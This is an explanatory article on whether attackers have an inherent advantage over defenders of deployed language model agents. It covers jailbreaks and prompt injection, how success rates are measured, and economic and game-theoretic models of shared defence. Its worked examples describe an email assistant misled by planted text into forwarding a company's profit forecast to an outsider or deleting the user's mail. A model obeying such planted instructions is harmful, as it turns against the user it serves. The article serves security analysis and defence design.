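# Offense-defense asymmetry in securing deployed language model agents

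## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the claim that attackers have the advantage

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions on a person's behalf, such as searching the web, opening files, running code or sending messages. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on agents that work through text alone. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. Security writers often hold that the attacker has the advantage in both cases, because the defender must stop every attack and a single success is enough for the attacker. Such a built-in difference between the two sides is called an offense-defense asymmetry. Whether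 it exists for agents depends on several facts about attacks and defences, most of which researchers can measure.

### An assistant that reads email

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as ordinary software joined to an AI model, usually with four components: the model, a memory, a set of tools, and the environment the tools can access. In an assistant that manages one person's email, for example, the memory holds notes from earlier sessions. One tool searches the mailbox and opens messages, and another sends email. The environment is the mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can write to it, so strangers control part of the environment.

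*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's working loop into six steps. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's email and a reply to anything urgent. The agent takes in this request along with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the application's builder. It may then look up background material in a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do. Next, the model produces a tool call, a line of text that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as the text and address of a message to send. Ordinary software carries out the call. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop starts again. If the call opened an email, the input now contains the sender's text alongside the user's request when the model produces its next call.

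Researchers have studied attacks on email assistants for years. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, warned of attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated assistant that could send email and invited the public to attack it; 839 people took part. They chose email because the danger was already real. Microsoft had issued a security notice about a prompt injection that arrived by email.

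### Two attacks on the same assistant

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user. For example, a user might want a hundred messages that trick people into giving up their bank passwords. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, so the user rewords the request, many times if necessary, until the model writes the messages, which harm the people who receive them.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and one message from an outsider contains an instruction to forward the company's profit forecast to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, it leaks the forecast, and the user may see only a normal summary. The planted text need not be in the message itself. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the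 example of a PDF whose hidden instructions lead an email assistant to delete the user's messages.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the model designer's intentions, from prompt injections, which work against the user's. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "direct prompt injection" when the user's own input overrides higher-ranking instructions, such as the system prompt, and "indirect prompt injection", a term that Greshake and colleagues introduced, when the instructions come from a third party. In work on agents, "prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

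A prompt injection can also be a jailbreak. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish how an attack enters from what it aims at, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. By that rule, a stranger's email that makes the assistant write password-stealing messages is both an injection and a jailbreak. An email that makes it forward the forecast is only an injection, assuming no policy forbids the assistant to forward documents. A model can be very good at recognising harmful requests and still obey the second email, because forwarding a forecast is harmless in itself and the only problem is that the wrong person asked for it. Kurakin and colleagues designed their tests around this problem, using planted instructions to make a random tool call that is unrelated to the user's task and need not do any direct harm.

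### Who the defender is

"The defender" is several parties. NIST notes that different organisations often train a model, deploy it and build applications on it. For jailbreaks, *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes white-box defenders, who can retrain the model or monitor its internal states, from black-box defenders, who can only filter or alter its inputs and outputs. The model's developer is a white-box defender. A company that rents the model over the internet and builds the email assistant around it is normally a black-box defender, but it also decides which tools the model gets. The provider of the sending tool, sometimes a third company, decides what that tool will accept, for instance whether it will send to an address the user has never written to. The user decides which mailbox to connect and which actions to approve.

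The user is not on this list when the attack is a jailbreak. The work then falls mostly on the company that runs the model or on a hired security vendor, which *AISA* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, describes as the two typical defenders. All four parties are on the same side against a prompt injection, but they are badly placed to act together. The developer does not know what will arrive in a given mailbox, the builder usually cannot change the model, and the user, who often suffers the loss, can do the least about the cause.

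### Instructions and data in one stream

Both attacks are possible because the system prompt, the user's request, the stranger's email and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes this sequence and produces a likely next token.

Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field such as the name box of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database engine can never run the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token from the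 text so far and have no separate category for instructions.

Developers wrap each part of a model's input in tags that give its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to rank the roles, so that it treats a tool's output as information and not as commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags govern how a model represents text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Since the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put an entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning, under the user tag. The classifiers still assigned the reasoning passages to the "reasoning" role with an average probability of 85%, the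 same as with the correct tags, and to the "user" role with only 2%, which shows that the style of the text affected the model's representation more than the tag did.

Attempts to make an agent leak data also succeeded more often when the measured confusion was higher, rising from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest across 1,000 attempts. This suggests that in the models Ye and colleagues examined, the label was a weak cue and an attacker could supply a stronger one. It does not rule out that better training could make models follow the labels reliably. Classifiers like these need a model's internal activity, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not give to outsiders, so there is no such direct measurement for those models.

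A shared channel also leaves the set of possible attacks without a boundary. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the older problem of fooling image classifiers. Researchers working on images mostly agreed to study small changes to a picture, for example changes of at most 8 steps to each pixel value on a scale of 255. A defender can therefore say exactly which inputs the defence must withstand, train against the worst of them and sometimes prove a guarantee. Even so, Rando and colleagues regard this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. With text, any input might be an attack, and nobody has defined a comparable limit for the emails that might mislead an assistant. The difference lies in this missing limit rather than in the number of possible inputs. A 50-token email, with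 100,000 possible tokens at each position, can take 10^250 forms, but the permitted changes to an ordinary photograph are more numerous still. A filter that blocks one known phrase does not block paraphrases of it, and David C warns against relying on such filters for this reason.

### How researchers measure an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds. For Kurakin and colleagues, an attempt is the single model turn that follows the planted text, and it succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the right settings. A scenario consists of a user's task, a set of tools, an attacker's goal and a place where the attacker can put text. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios, and their success rate is the share in which the attack succeeded.

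An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 3%. The rate per scenario is also 3% if all 30 successes fall in three scenarios, but it is 30% if they fall in 30 different ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, reports an average success rate over five malicious tasks of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

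Jailbreak figures are less reliable than injection figures because success is harder to check. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, an email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences failed to detect it, and the model then called the sending tool with the right contents. A computer can check all of these conditions. For a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the answer was really harmful. Language models often do this judging, and Rando and colleagues point out that they may count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

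Attackers also differ in how much they can see, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and can compute how each change to the input would shift the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished output.

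A stranger who writes to the email assistant may have less than any of these, since the assistant's answer goes to the user. NIST separates the ability to query a model from the ability to change the material it reads, and the stranger starts with only the second. This limit may be temporary, because the stranger can often open an account with the same product and practise on a private mailbox. The contest fell between these two situations. Participants could not see the model's output, but they knew in general how each defence worked and learned after every submission which stages it had passed.

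Tests also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises each attack based on the result of the last. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests support a claim of robustness. They assume that the attacker knows the system's design, which is an old convention in security research. A good score on a static test shows that the defence stops the attacks on the list, but not that it would stop a new one. Some defences have had nearly opposite results on the two kinds of test.

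### The claim in four parts

Sysdig, a security company, describes the asymmetry in economic terms: "An attacker needs one prompt that works", while defenders have to block every malicious instruction in every email, document and web page that the agent touches. This combines four separate claims, about timing, repetition, choice of target and cost, and any of them could be true while the others are false. It also implies that a single success is decisive, but that depends on what the agent can do once misled.

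The claim about timing is that the attacker moves after the defender. When a company releases an email assistant, an attacker can study its safeguards before writing an attack. One way to measure this advantage is to have the same attackers target the same defence with and without knowing how it works. A further question is whether the advantage lasts when the defender can change the defence in response.

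How much repetition helps an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and what can be learned from it. If a stranger can send the assistant a thousand emails, a small chance of success on each might add up to near certainty, but it might not if most of them fail for the same reason, or if the provider notices the first fifty and blocks the sender. Measuring this requires success rates at many different numbers of attempts, since a single figure cannot show whether the success rate keeps rising or levels off.

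Whether an attacker can pick the weakest point depends on how the safeguards fit together. If the assistant reads email, calendar entries and shared documents, and only the email is filtered, the attacker will use one of the others. But if the safeguards stand one behind another, the attacker must succeed at every stage. For example, a malicious email may have to be retrieved, escape detection and trigger exactly the right tool call. Economists have models for protection that depends on the weakest contributor, on the best one, or on the sum of everyone's efforts, and the choice of model affects whether the attacker can be expected to pick the weakest point.

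The remaining claim is that attacking is cheaper than defending. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker that Kurakin and colleagues built in 2026 is a swarm of cooperating AI agents, which is a different kind of expense. Defenders have to spend on training and filters, and a cautious assistant also refuses some legitimate requests. Both sides can benefit repeatedly from the same work, since one improvement to a model protects everyone who uses it and one attack may work on many tasks or models. Comparing the two sides therefore requires knowing how much a successful attack costs, how much it is worth to the attacker, and how much the defender would have to spend to raise that cost.

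## Weakest link, best shot and total effort: three models of shared defence

The claim that an attacker can pick the weakest point assumes that a system is only as safe as its worst-protected part. Economists treat this as one of several ways people's efforts can combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of the members' contributions. Hirshleifer described a weakest-link rule, under which the amount equals the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it equals the largest.

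Anderson and Moore retell Hirshleifer's illustrations in *Information Security Economics*. On the island of Anarchia, each family builds its own stretch of the flood defences, so the laziest family determines how safe the island is. A city under missile attack depends on the best defensive shot.

Hirshleifer's main result concerns free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving the work to others. People fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and further short under the best-shot rule. This is because nobody on Anarchia can rely on the neighbours' dykes, whereas anyone in the city can hope that someone else will shoot down the missile. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction in experiments where people contributed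 in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. However, the result is about how hard people try, so a weakest-link system can have very little free riding and still be poorly protected.

### Varian's model and a worked example

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies the three rules to computer systems. Suppose two parties protect one system. Party i puts in effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The level of protection F is x₁ + x₂ under total effort, the smaller of the two efforts under weakest link, and the larger under best shot. The system works with probability P(F), which rises with F at a decreasing rate. Party i's expected payoff is therefore vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ.

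In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing its own effort alone. The social optimum is the pair of efforts that gives the largest combined payoff. The parties might reach it if they could make a binding agreement.

For a numerical example, let P(F) = 1 − exp(−F), so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. The two parties are a company that builds an email assistant and a customer that uses it. Effort costs each of them 1 per unit. A working assistant is worth 8 to the builder and 4 to the customer.

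Under total effort, an extra unit of work is worth about 8 × exp(−F) to the builder. The builder stops when this falls to 1, the cost of the unit, at F = ln 8, or about 2.08. The system then holds with probability 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. The customer would stop at a total of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the builder has already passed that, so the customer does nothing. In general, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work. The two together value the assistant at 12, so the optimum is F = ln 12, which gives 91.7%. The builder stops short of this because it ignores the customer's value of 4.

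Under weakest link, effort beyond the other party's level is wasted. The customer will not go past ln 4, so the builder stops there too and protection is 75%. This is the best of many equilibria. In one of the worse ones, neither party makes any effort because each expects the other to make none. The optimum is also lower than under total effort, because both parties must now exert effort for every unit of protection. Setting 12 × exp(−x) equal to the joint cost of 2 gives an effort of ln 6 each and protection of 83.3%.

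Under best shot only one party works, but it can be either one. If the builder works, protection is again 87.5%. If the customer has already put in ln 4, the builder gets 75% protection without any effort, a payoff of 6. Doing the work itself would give it 7 − 2.08 = 4.92, so it does nothing. This cannot happen under total effort, because the builder would do better by adding 0.69 to the customer's 1.39. In the workshop version of the paper, Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and misses this second equilibrium. The optimum is 91.7% protection, with one party doing all the work.

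| How efforts combine | Who works if each party decides alone | Protection | Protection at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The builder | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Weakest link | Both, equally | 75% at most | 83.3% |
| Best shot | The builder or the customer | 87.5% or 75% | 91.7% |

Because the two parties value the assistant unequally, the shortfall under weakest link (8.3 percentage points) is twice that under total effort, which seems to contradict Hirshleifer. If the assistant were worth 6 to each party, both would be willing to raise their effort to ln 6 under weakest link, which is exactly the optimum, while total effort would give 83.3% against an optimum of 91.7%. A weakest-link system falls short of the optimum when one member cares much less than the others, or when effort costs that member much more.

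The number of members matters for the same reason. Varian shows that if members' costs vary at random, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the member with the lowest cost sets the level of effort. Adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the member with the highest cost sets the level. If all members are identical, adding more changes neither the total-effort equilibrium nor the best weakest-link equilibrium.

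### Order of moves, liability and an adversary

So far the parties have chosen at the same time. Under total effort, protection may be lower if one of them can commit first. A builder that moves first can do nothing and leave the customer to supply ln 4. This raises the builder's payoff from 4.92 to 6 but lowers protection from 87.5% to 75%. The builder would do the work itself only if it valued the assistant at about 15 or more. If the customer moves first, it does nothing and the builder works as before. Varian therefore advises letting the party with the lower ratio of value to cost go first. Under weakest link, moving in turn helps because the first party knows that the other will match its effort up to a point. The only equilibrium left is then the best one, at 75%.

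This matters for language model agents because the model's developer usually chooses its defences before its customers do. A developer that expects customers to add their own filters has a reason to do less itself, at least where security depends on the sum of their efforts.

Varian also asks which legal rules would bring the parties to the optimum. Under total effort, the party that can prevent failure most cheaply should be fined the amount that failure costs everyone else. A builder that must pay 4 whenever the assistant fails will act as though the assistant were worth 12 to it, which raises protection to 91.7%. The fine can go to the customer as compensation. Full compensation removes the customer's reason to make any effort, but this doesn't reduce protection because the customer was already making none.

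Under weakest link, the same compensation would work very badly, because the customer would make no effort and that would set the level of security for both parties. Varian recommends a negligence rule instead. A court sets a standard of due care, here an effort of ln 6, and a party pays for the other's loss only if it fell below the standard. A customer who fell short would face the builder's loss of 8 on top of its own loss of 4, which is enough to make it comply.

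Varian brings in an attacker only at the end, whose effort y subtracts from the defender's effort x, so that protection depends on x − y. Neither side has a built-in advantage in this model, because the outcome depends on each side's cost per unit of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attacker keeps attacking.

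The result is less reliable than it looks, because it considers only small changes of effort. If defence has diminishing returns, attack has increasing ones, since each further unit of attack cancels a more valuable unit of defence. Suppose the builder, with its 2.08 units of effort, faces an attacker who gains 4 from a failure and also pays 1 per unit. By Varian's rule the attacker should make no effort and expect a payoff of 0.5, from the one-in-eight chance that the system fails anyway. But an effort of 2.08 would cancel the whole defence and bring the attacker 4 − 2.08 = 1.92. The attacker here stays away only if its budget is below about 1.26 units, so budget can matter as much as the price of each attempt.

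### Self-insurance and the weakest target

In Varian's model, the parties can only invest in protection, such as a firewall, which makes failure less likely. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds self-insurance, or loss limitation, such as a backup, which reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. For an email assistant, training the language model to ignore planted instructions is protection, while keeping deleted messages recoverable is self-insurance.

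In their model, a player's payoff is M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs. The player starts with wealth M, faces an attack with probability p, and loses L if the attack succeeds. The player chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, each between 0 and 1, at unit costs b and c. H is the protection that results from everyone's choices of e under whichever rule applies. Self-insurance helps only the player who buys it, but it works no matter what the others do.

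This matters most under weakest link. Suppose the expected loss pL is 10, full protection costs b = 2 and full self-insurance costs c = 4. Protection is cheaper if everyone protects. But if the least protected player starts below (pL − c)/(pL − b), here 75%, every player does better to self-insure and drop protection. This makes large groups fragile. If each of 100 players has an independent 1% chance of making no effort, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes none, which renders everyone else's protection worthless. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumour of a defection can push a large group into self-insurance.

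Under total effort, each of N players gets back only 1/N of the protection it pays for, so a player will protect fully only if its expected loss is more than N times the cost of protection and insurance is very expensive. Under best shot, one player would ideally protect everyone. Without coordination, the players keep switching between all protecting and all free riding, although having a single protector is stable once one player has taken the job, as in the worked example. Grossklags and colleagues find that best shot would gain the most from central direction.

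They also added a game of their own, the weakest target, in which the attacker hits only the least protected player. A spammer who wants control of some computers, and does not care whose, might attack this way. Every player wants to be slightly better protected than the worst, so no fixed set of choices is stable. The players almost always spend more on protection than is best for the group, because much of that spending only moves the attack to someone else. A central planner would leave one player unprotected, insuring that player if insurance is affordable, or would set up a decoy computer to draw the attacks.

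The tools of a single assistant thus pose a weakest-link problem, because an attack that gets in through the calendar can compromise the whole assistant, including the well-guarded mailbox. The assistants of different companies fit the weakest-target game instead, because when an attacker takes over one company's assistant, another company may be safer, at least if the attacker wanted only one victim. In practice, however, many weak targets go unattacked.

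### Which rule fits which part of an agent

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore matched the three rules to jobs in a software company. A program's correctness can depend on the minimum effort, because the most careless programmer introduces the flaw. Testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Other things depend on the best effort of an "individual champion", and their later survey gives a security architect as an example. They advised software companies to hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. Each extra programmer could lower the minimum, while each extra tester adds to the total.

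An agent's tools and data sources are like the programmers in Anderson and Moore's example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, says that every tool an agent can use increases its exposure. The attacker can use whichever tool is least protected, so Anderson and Moore's advice would be to connect few tools and choose them well. The brief also says that some developers already keep directories of vetted tools but let users add others. A single careless addition can lower the minimum level of protection again.

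A tool counts as a link in this sense only if outsiders can put text where the tool will read it and an agent misled by that text can do harm. A folder that only its owner can write to may be of no use to an outsider, even if it has no safeguards.

The set of possible inputs is also partly like a weakest link, since an attacker needs only one email that works. The minimum correctly describes how exposed the assistant is to an attacker who can find the worst case. But Hirshleifer's and Varian's conclusions about who will work and who will free-ride do not carry over, because they depend on separate parties who can shirk, like the families on Anarchia. Nobody is in charge of a particular email wording, since one language model handles them all, and training it against one attack may also strengthen it against others.

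Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, fits total effort fairly well. A hundred hours of testing by the developer and another hundred by a customer should turn up more flaws than either would alone, though returns diminish as testers rediscover the same ones. If so, Varian's result implies that the party with the most at stake relative to its costs will do nearly all the testing. But hours add up only if the findings reach someone who can act on them. A customer that discovers the model obeys a certain kind of planted instruction usually cannot retrain the model, so its work protects nobody else unless it tells the developer.

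System design is closer to best shot. Suppose the sending tool refuses to send to any address the user has never written to. A planted instruction to send the profit forecast to a stranger then fails even if the attacker has completely misled the language model, and training the model further adds no protection against that attack. Similarly, when a developer builds a safeguard into a model that thousands of companies rent, one good version serves them all. The risk is the 75% outcome in the worked example, where a mediocre safeguard already exists and the party that could build a better one decides not to.

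Best shot applies only to attacks that the strongest safeguard covers. For example, the rule about addresses does not stop an attacker from having messages deleted. Several imperfect safeguards in a row can also do better than the best one alone if they fail for different reasons, and none of the three models captures this.

Relying on one safeguard also means that everyone fails together. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), a longer paper by Grossklags and the same co-authors, notes that when all users run similar software, attackers can easily repeat an attack that has worked once. Using different language models may not prevent this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that jailbreaks transfer between models and warns of correlated failures among agents.

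Attackers who share their findings also follow a best-shot rule. Once one of them finds a working attack, the others can copy it, so the group is as strong as its most successful member. If the defenders are in a weakest-link position, all of them have to make an effort, while only one attacker does. In this case, the economic models come closest to the common claim that attackers have the advantage.

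The theory of free riding applies to attackers too. Someone who expects a stranger to publish a jailbreak next week has little reason to look for one this week, and a finder who gives an attack away earns nothing when others use it. Hirshleifer's result implies that attackers who share their finds freely should search less than would be best for them as a group. Attackers who sell their finds or want recognition still have a reason to search. Publishing also has a drawback for attackers, because defenders can read the same forums.

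### Who is responsible, and who bears the loss

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers (the companies that offer agents to users), tool providers, users, and the websites and merchants that agents deal with. Those websites and merchants may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers can run agents in isolated environments, restrict their access, check inputs and outputs, and watch for unusual behaviour. The possible damage grows with the permissions users grant. The Forum groups tool providers with the makers of the harness, the software that runs the loop around the model. It describes what these companies supply but gives them no specific task, even though each tool is a possible weakest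 link.

In Grossklags and colleagues' terms, a user who withholds a permission is mostly self-insuring. The attack may be just as likely to mislead the agent, but it can take less. Deployers provide both protection and self-insurance, and because they choose many of the tools, they also influence how many links the chain has.

A list of responsibilities does not give anyone a reason to carry them out. Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. American banks generally had to pay for disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff who grew careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. A comparison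 of two countries cannot rule out other causes, but the result fits Varian's model, in which a party with little to lose makes little effort.

The same may be true of agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. Under current rules, a person who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory or retrieval system that caused the error is not. The paper adds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

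*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains over access fees with the firms that will use its model. The provider has no liability for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, so its only reason to invest is what the firms will pay for a safer model. Real developers have more at stake, since they can lose customers after a public failure. But if a developer's stake is small and its part of the defence is a weakest link, Varian's result implies that its effort will limit everyone's protection, however much the deployers and users care.

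### The missing attacker

These models explain why separate parties may do too little for their shared defence. A company that owns the model, the assistant and every tool avoids this incentive problem because it has nobody to free-ride on, but it still has the technical problem of securing its least protected tool.

Most of the models also have no attacker who makes decisions. In the payoff that Grossklags and colleagues use, attacks arrive with a fixed probability whatever the defenders do. The attacker in their weakest-target game chooses a victim but not how much effort to spend. Varian's attacker chooses how much effort to spend, but faces a single defence and so can't search for a weak point.

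The way efforts combine depends partly on the attacker. Suppose the assistant's safeguards stop 90% of attacks through email, 90% through the calendar and 50% through shared documents. An attacker who knows this will use the documents and succeed half the time, which makes the assistant a weakest-link system. An attacker who picks a route at random succeeds 23% of the time, because protection is then the average of the three figures, which is how Grossklags and colleagues define total effort. If the builder improves the email safeguard from 90% to 99%, the random attacker's success rate falls to 20%, but the informed attacker still succeeds half the time.

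## What an attacker gains by moving after the defender

An attacker who knows which of an assistant's safeguards is weakest does better than one who has to guess. Game theory describes this advantage through the order in which the two sides choose. Let u(D, A) be the chance that attack A succeeds against defence D. If the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice, the attacker picks whichever attack has the highest u against that defence. A sensible defender expects this and picks the defence whose worst case is least bad. The attacker's chance of success is then

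min_D max_A u(D, A),

which means the smallest value, over all defences, of the largest value over all attacks. A game in which one side commits and the other responds to the commitment is a Stackelberg game. A company that releases an assistant with a static defence is the side that commits.

### Seeing the defence first

Suppose the company can afford a thorough check on incoming email or on shared documents, but not both. The attacker's chance of success might be as follows.

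| | Attack through email | Attack through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough check on email | 10% | 70% |
| Thorough check on documents | 50% | 10% |

An attacker who sees that the company checks email will attack through documents and succeed 70% of the time, while one who sees that it checks documents will use email and succeed 50% of the time. The company therefore does best to check documents. If the attacker had to commit first, the company could check whichever channel the attacker chose and limit the success rate to 10%, so moving second raises the attacker's success rate by 40 percentage points.

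The company can reduce the attacker's advantage by choosing at random which check to run. Suppose the software runs the email check 40% of the time and the document check 60% of the time. An attack through email then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%, and an attack through documents also comes to 34%. This holds even if the attacker knows these odds, as long as it cannot see which check is running when it attacks. An attacker who randomly uses email 60% of the time and documents 40% of the time can likewise guarantee itself a 34% chance of success whatever the company does, so once both sides randomise, it no longer matters who moves first.

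*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a result of this kind for image classifiers, without restricting the attacker to a finite list of attacks. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows how a defender can get the improvement. The defender finds the best attack on a fixed classifier, adds a second classifier that resists that attack, and randomly switches between the two.

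These results are for a single attempt, but randomness can hurt a defender when the attacker can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Suppose a randomised filter stops a given malicious email 90% of the time. An attacker who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same email may also miss 10% of malicious emails, but resending an email it has stopped achieves nothing.

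Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. A version that always used the same noise resisted resubmitted pictures better. Another defence adds noise and then cleans up the picture. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but three fixed patterns used in turn did as well as fresh noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated, even if the agent's filter is completely fixed.

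A company could instead make the random choice once, perhaps separately for each customer, and keep the result secret. In the example, an attacker who wrongly expects the email check will attack through documents and succeed only 10% of the time, while one who guesses correctly will succeed 50% of the time. The secrecy helps only until the attacker learns which check is in use, and an attacker who can practise on the product may soon discover it. Security engineers therefore prefer to rely on secrets they can easily replace, such as passwords, rather than on a secret design.

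Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat each round of a multi-turn jailbreak as a small Stackelberg game. The model commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. The best reply therefore depends on what the attacker could do with it later. For example, declining a request and offering a safer topic avoids an immediate failure, but the offer may give the attacker material for a follow-up. In principle, one could find the best replies by working backwards from the end of the conversation, but there are far too many possible prompts. Han and Zhu's defence instead samples prompts close to the current one and blocks that area if many of them would succeed. These samples provide little information about attacks of a quite different kind.

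### A game of disguises

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimax formulation to study how well a defender with a limited budget can do against jailbreaks. The attacker starts with an intent i, such as getting the model to write a hateful letter, and each intent has a probability p(i). The attacker disguises the request by combining k "skills" from a set S, such as metaphor, verse or technical jargon. S^(k) is the set of all combinations of k skills, and |S^(k)| is its size. The model answers the disguised request, and a filter that sees both the request and the answer decides whether to block the answer. The attacker scores 1 if the answer gets through and 0 otherwise.

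The defender divides a total effort c among pairs, each made up of an intent and a combination. In the simplest version, the effort assigned to a pair equals the chance of blocking it, up to a maximum of 1. The attacker sees this division and, for each intent, uses the combination least likely to be blocked.

For any one intent this is a weakest-link problem, because extra effort on some combinations is wasted if the attacker can use another. The defender should therefore spread its effort for that intent evenly. One unit of effort then reduces the attacker's overall success by p(i)/|S^(k)|, which is largest for the most likely intent, so the defender spends the whole budget there. As long as c is no larger than |S^(k)|, the attacker's success at equilibrium is

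J* = 1 − (c / |S^(k)|) × max p(i).

Suppose there are 20 skills, a defender's budget of 20 and ten equally likely intents. With k = 1 there are 20 combinations, so the defender can block one intent completely and J* is 0.90. With k = 3 there are 1,140 combinations, and J* rises to about 0.998. Bringing it back to 0.90 would take a budget of 1,140, which is 57 times as large. J* is high even at k = 1 because the budget is small. Blocking all ten intents would take a budget of 200 at k = 1 and 11,400 at k = 3.

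Wu and colleagues conclude that the attacker has an inherent advantage. In their game, that advantage comes from the large number of combinations, each of which the defender has to spend effort on separately, and not from moving second. Because the defender has spread its effort evenly, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence and picked a combination at random would do just as well as one who could see it. Seeing the defence helps only if the defender has spread its effort badly.

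### Defences that generalise

The formula for J* assumes that the defender must protect against each disguise separately, but Wu and colleagues' general model does not. In that model, a matrix T describes how protection carries over from one disguise to another. The entry for t and s is the protection against combination s that the defender gets from a unit of effort on combination t. The formula assumes T = I, the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A model that has learned to recognise a harmful request written as a poem is then no better at recognising the same request written as a song. Wu and colleagues call this case conservative and defend it as a safety margin. It also makes the game simple enough to solve with one short formula.

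The conclusion changes a great deal if effort spent on one combination protects the others even slightly. The table shows the same example when each unit of effort also gives every other combination 1% or 10% of the protection it gives its target.

| Skills combined (k) | Combinations | J* with no carry-over | J* with 1% | J* with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.79 |
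| 3 | 1,140 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.80 |

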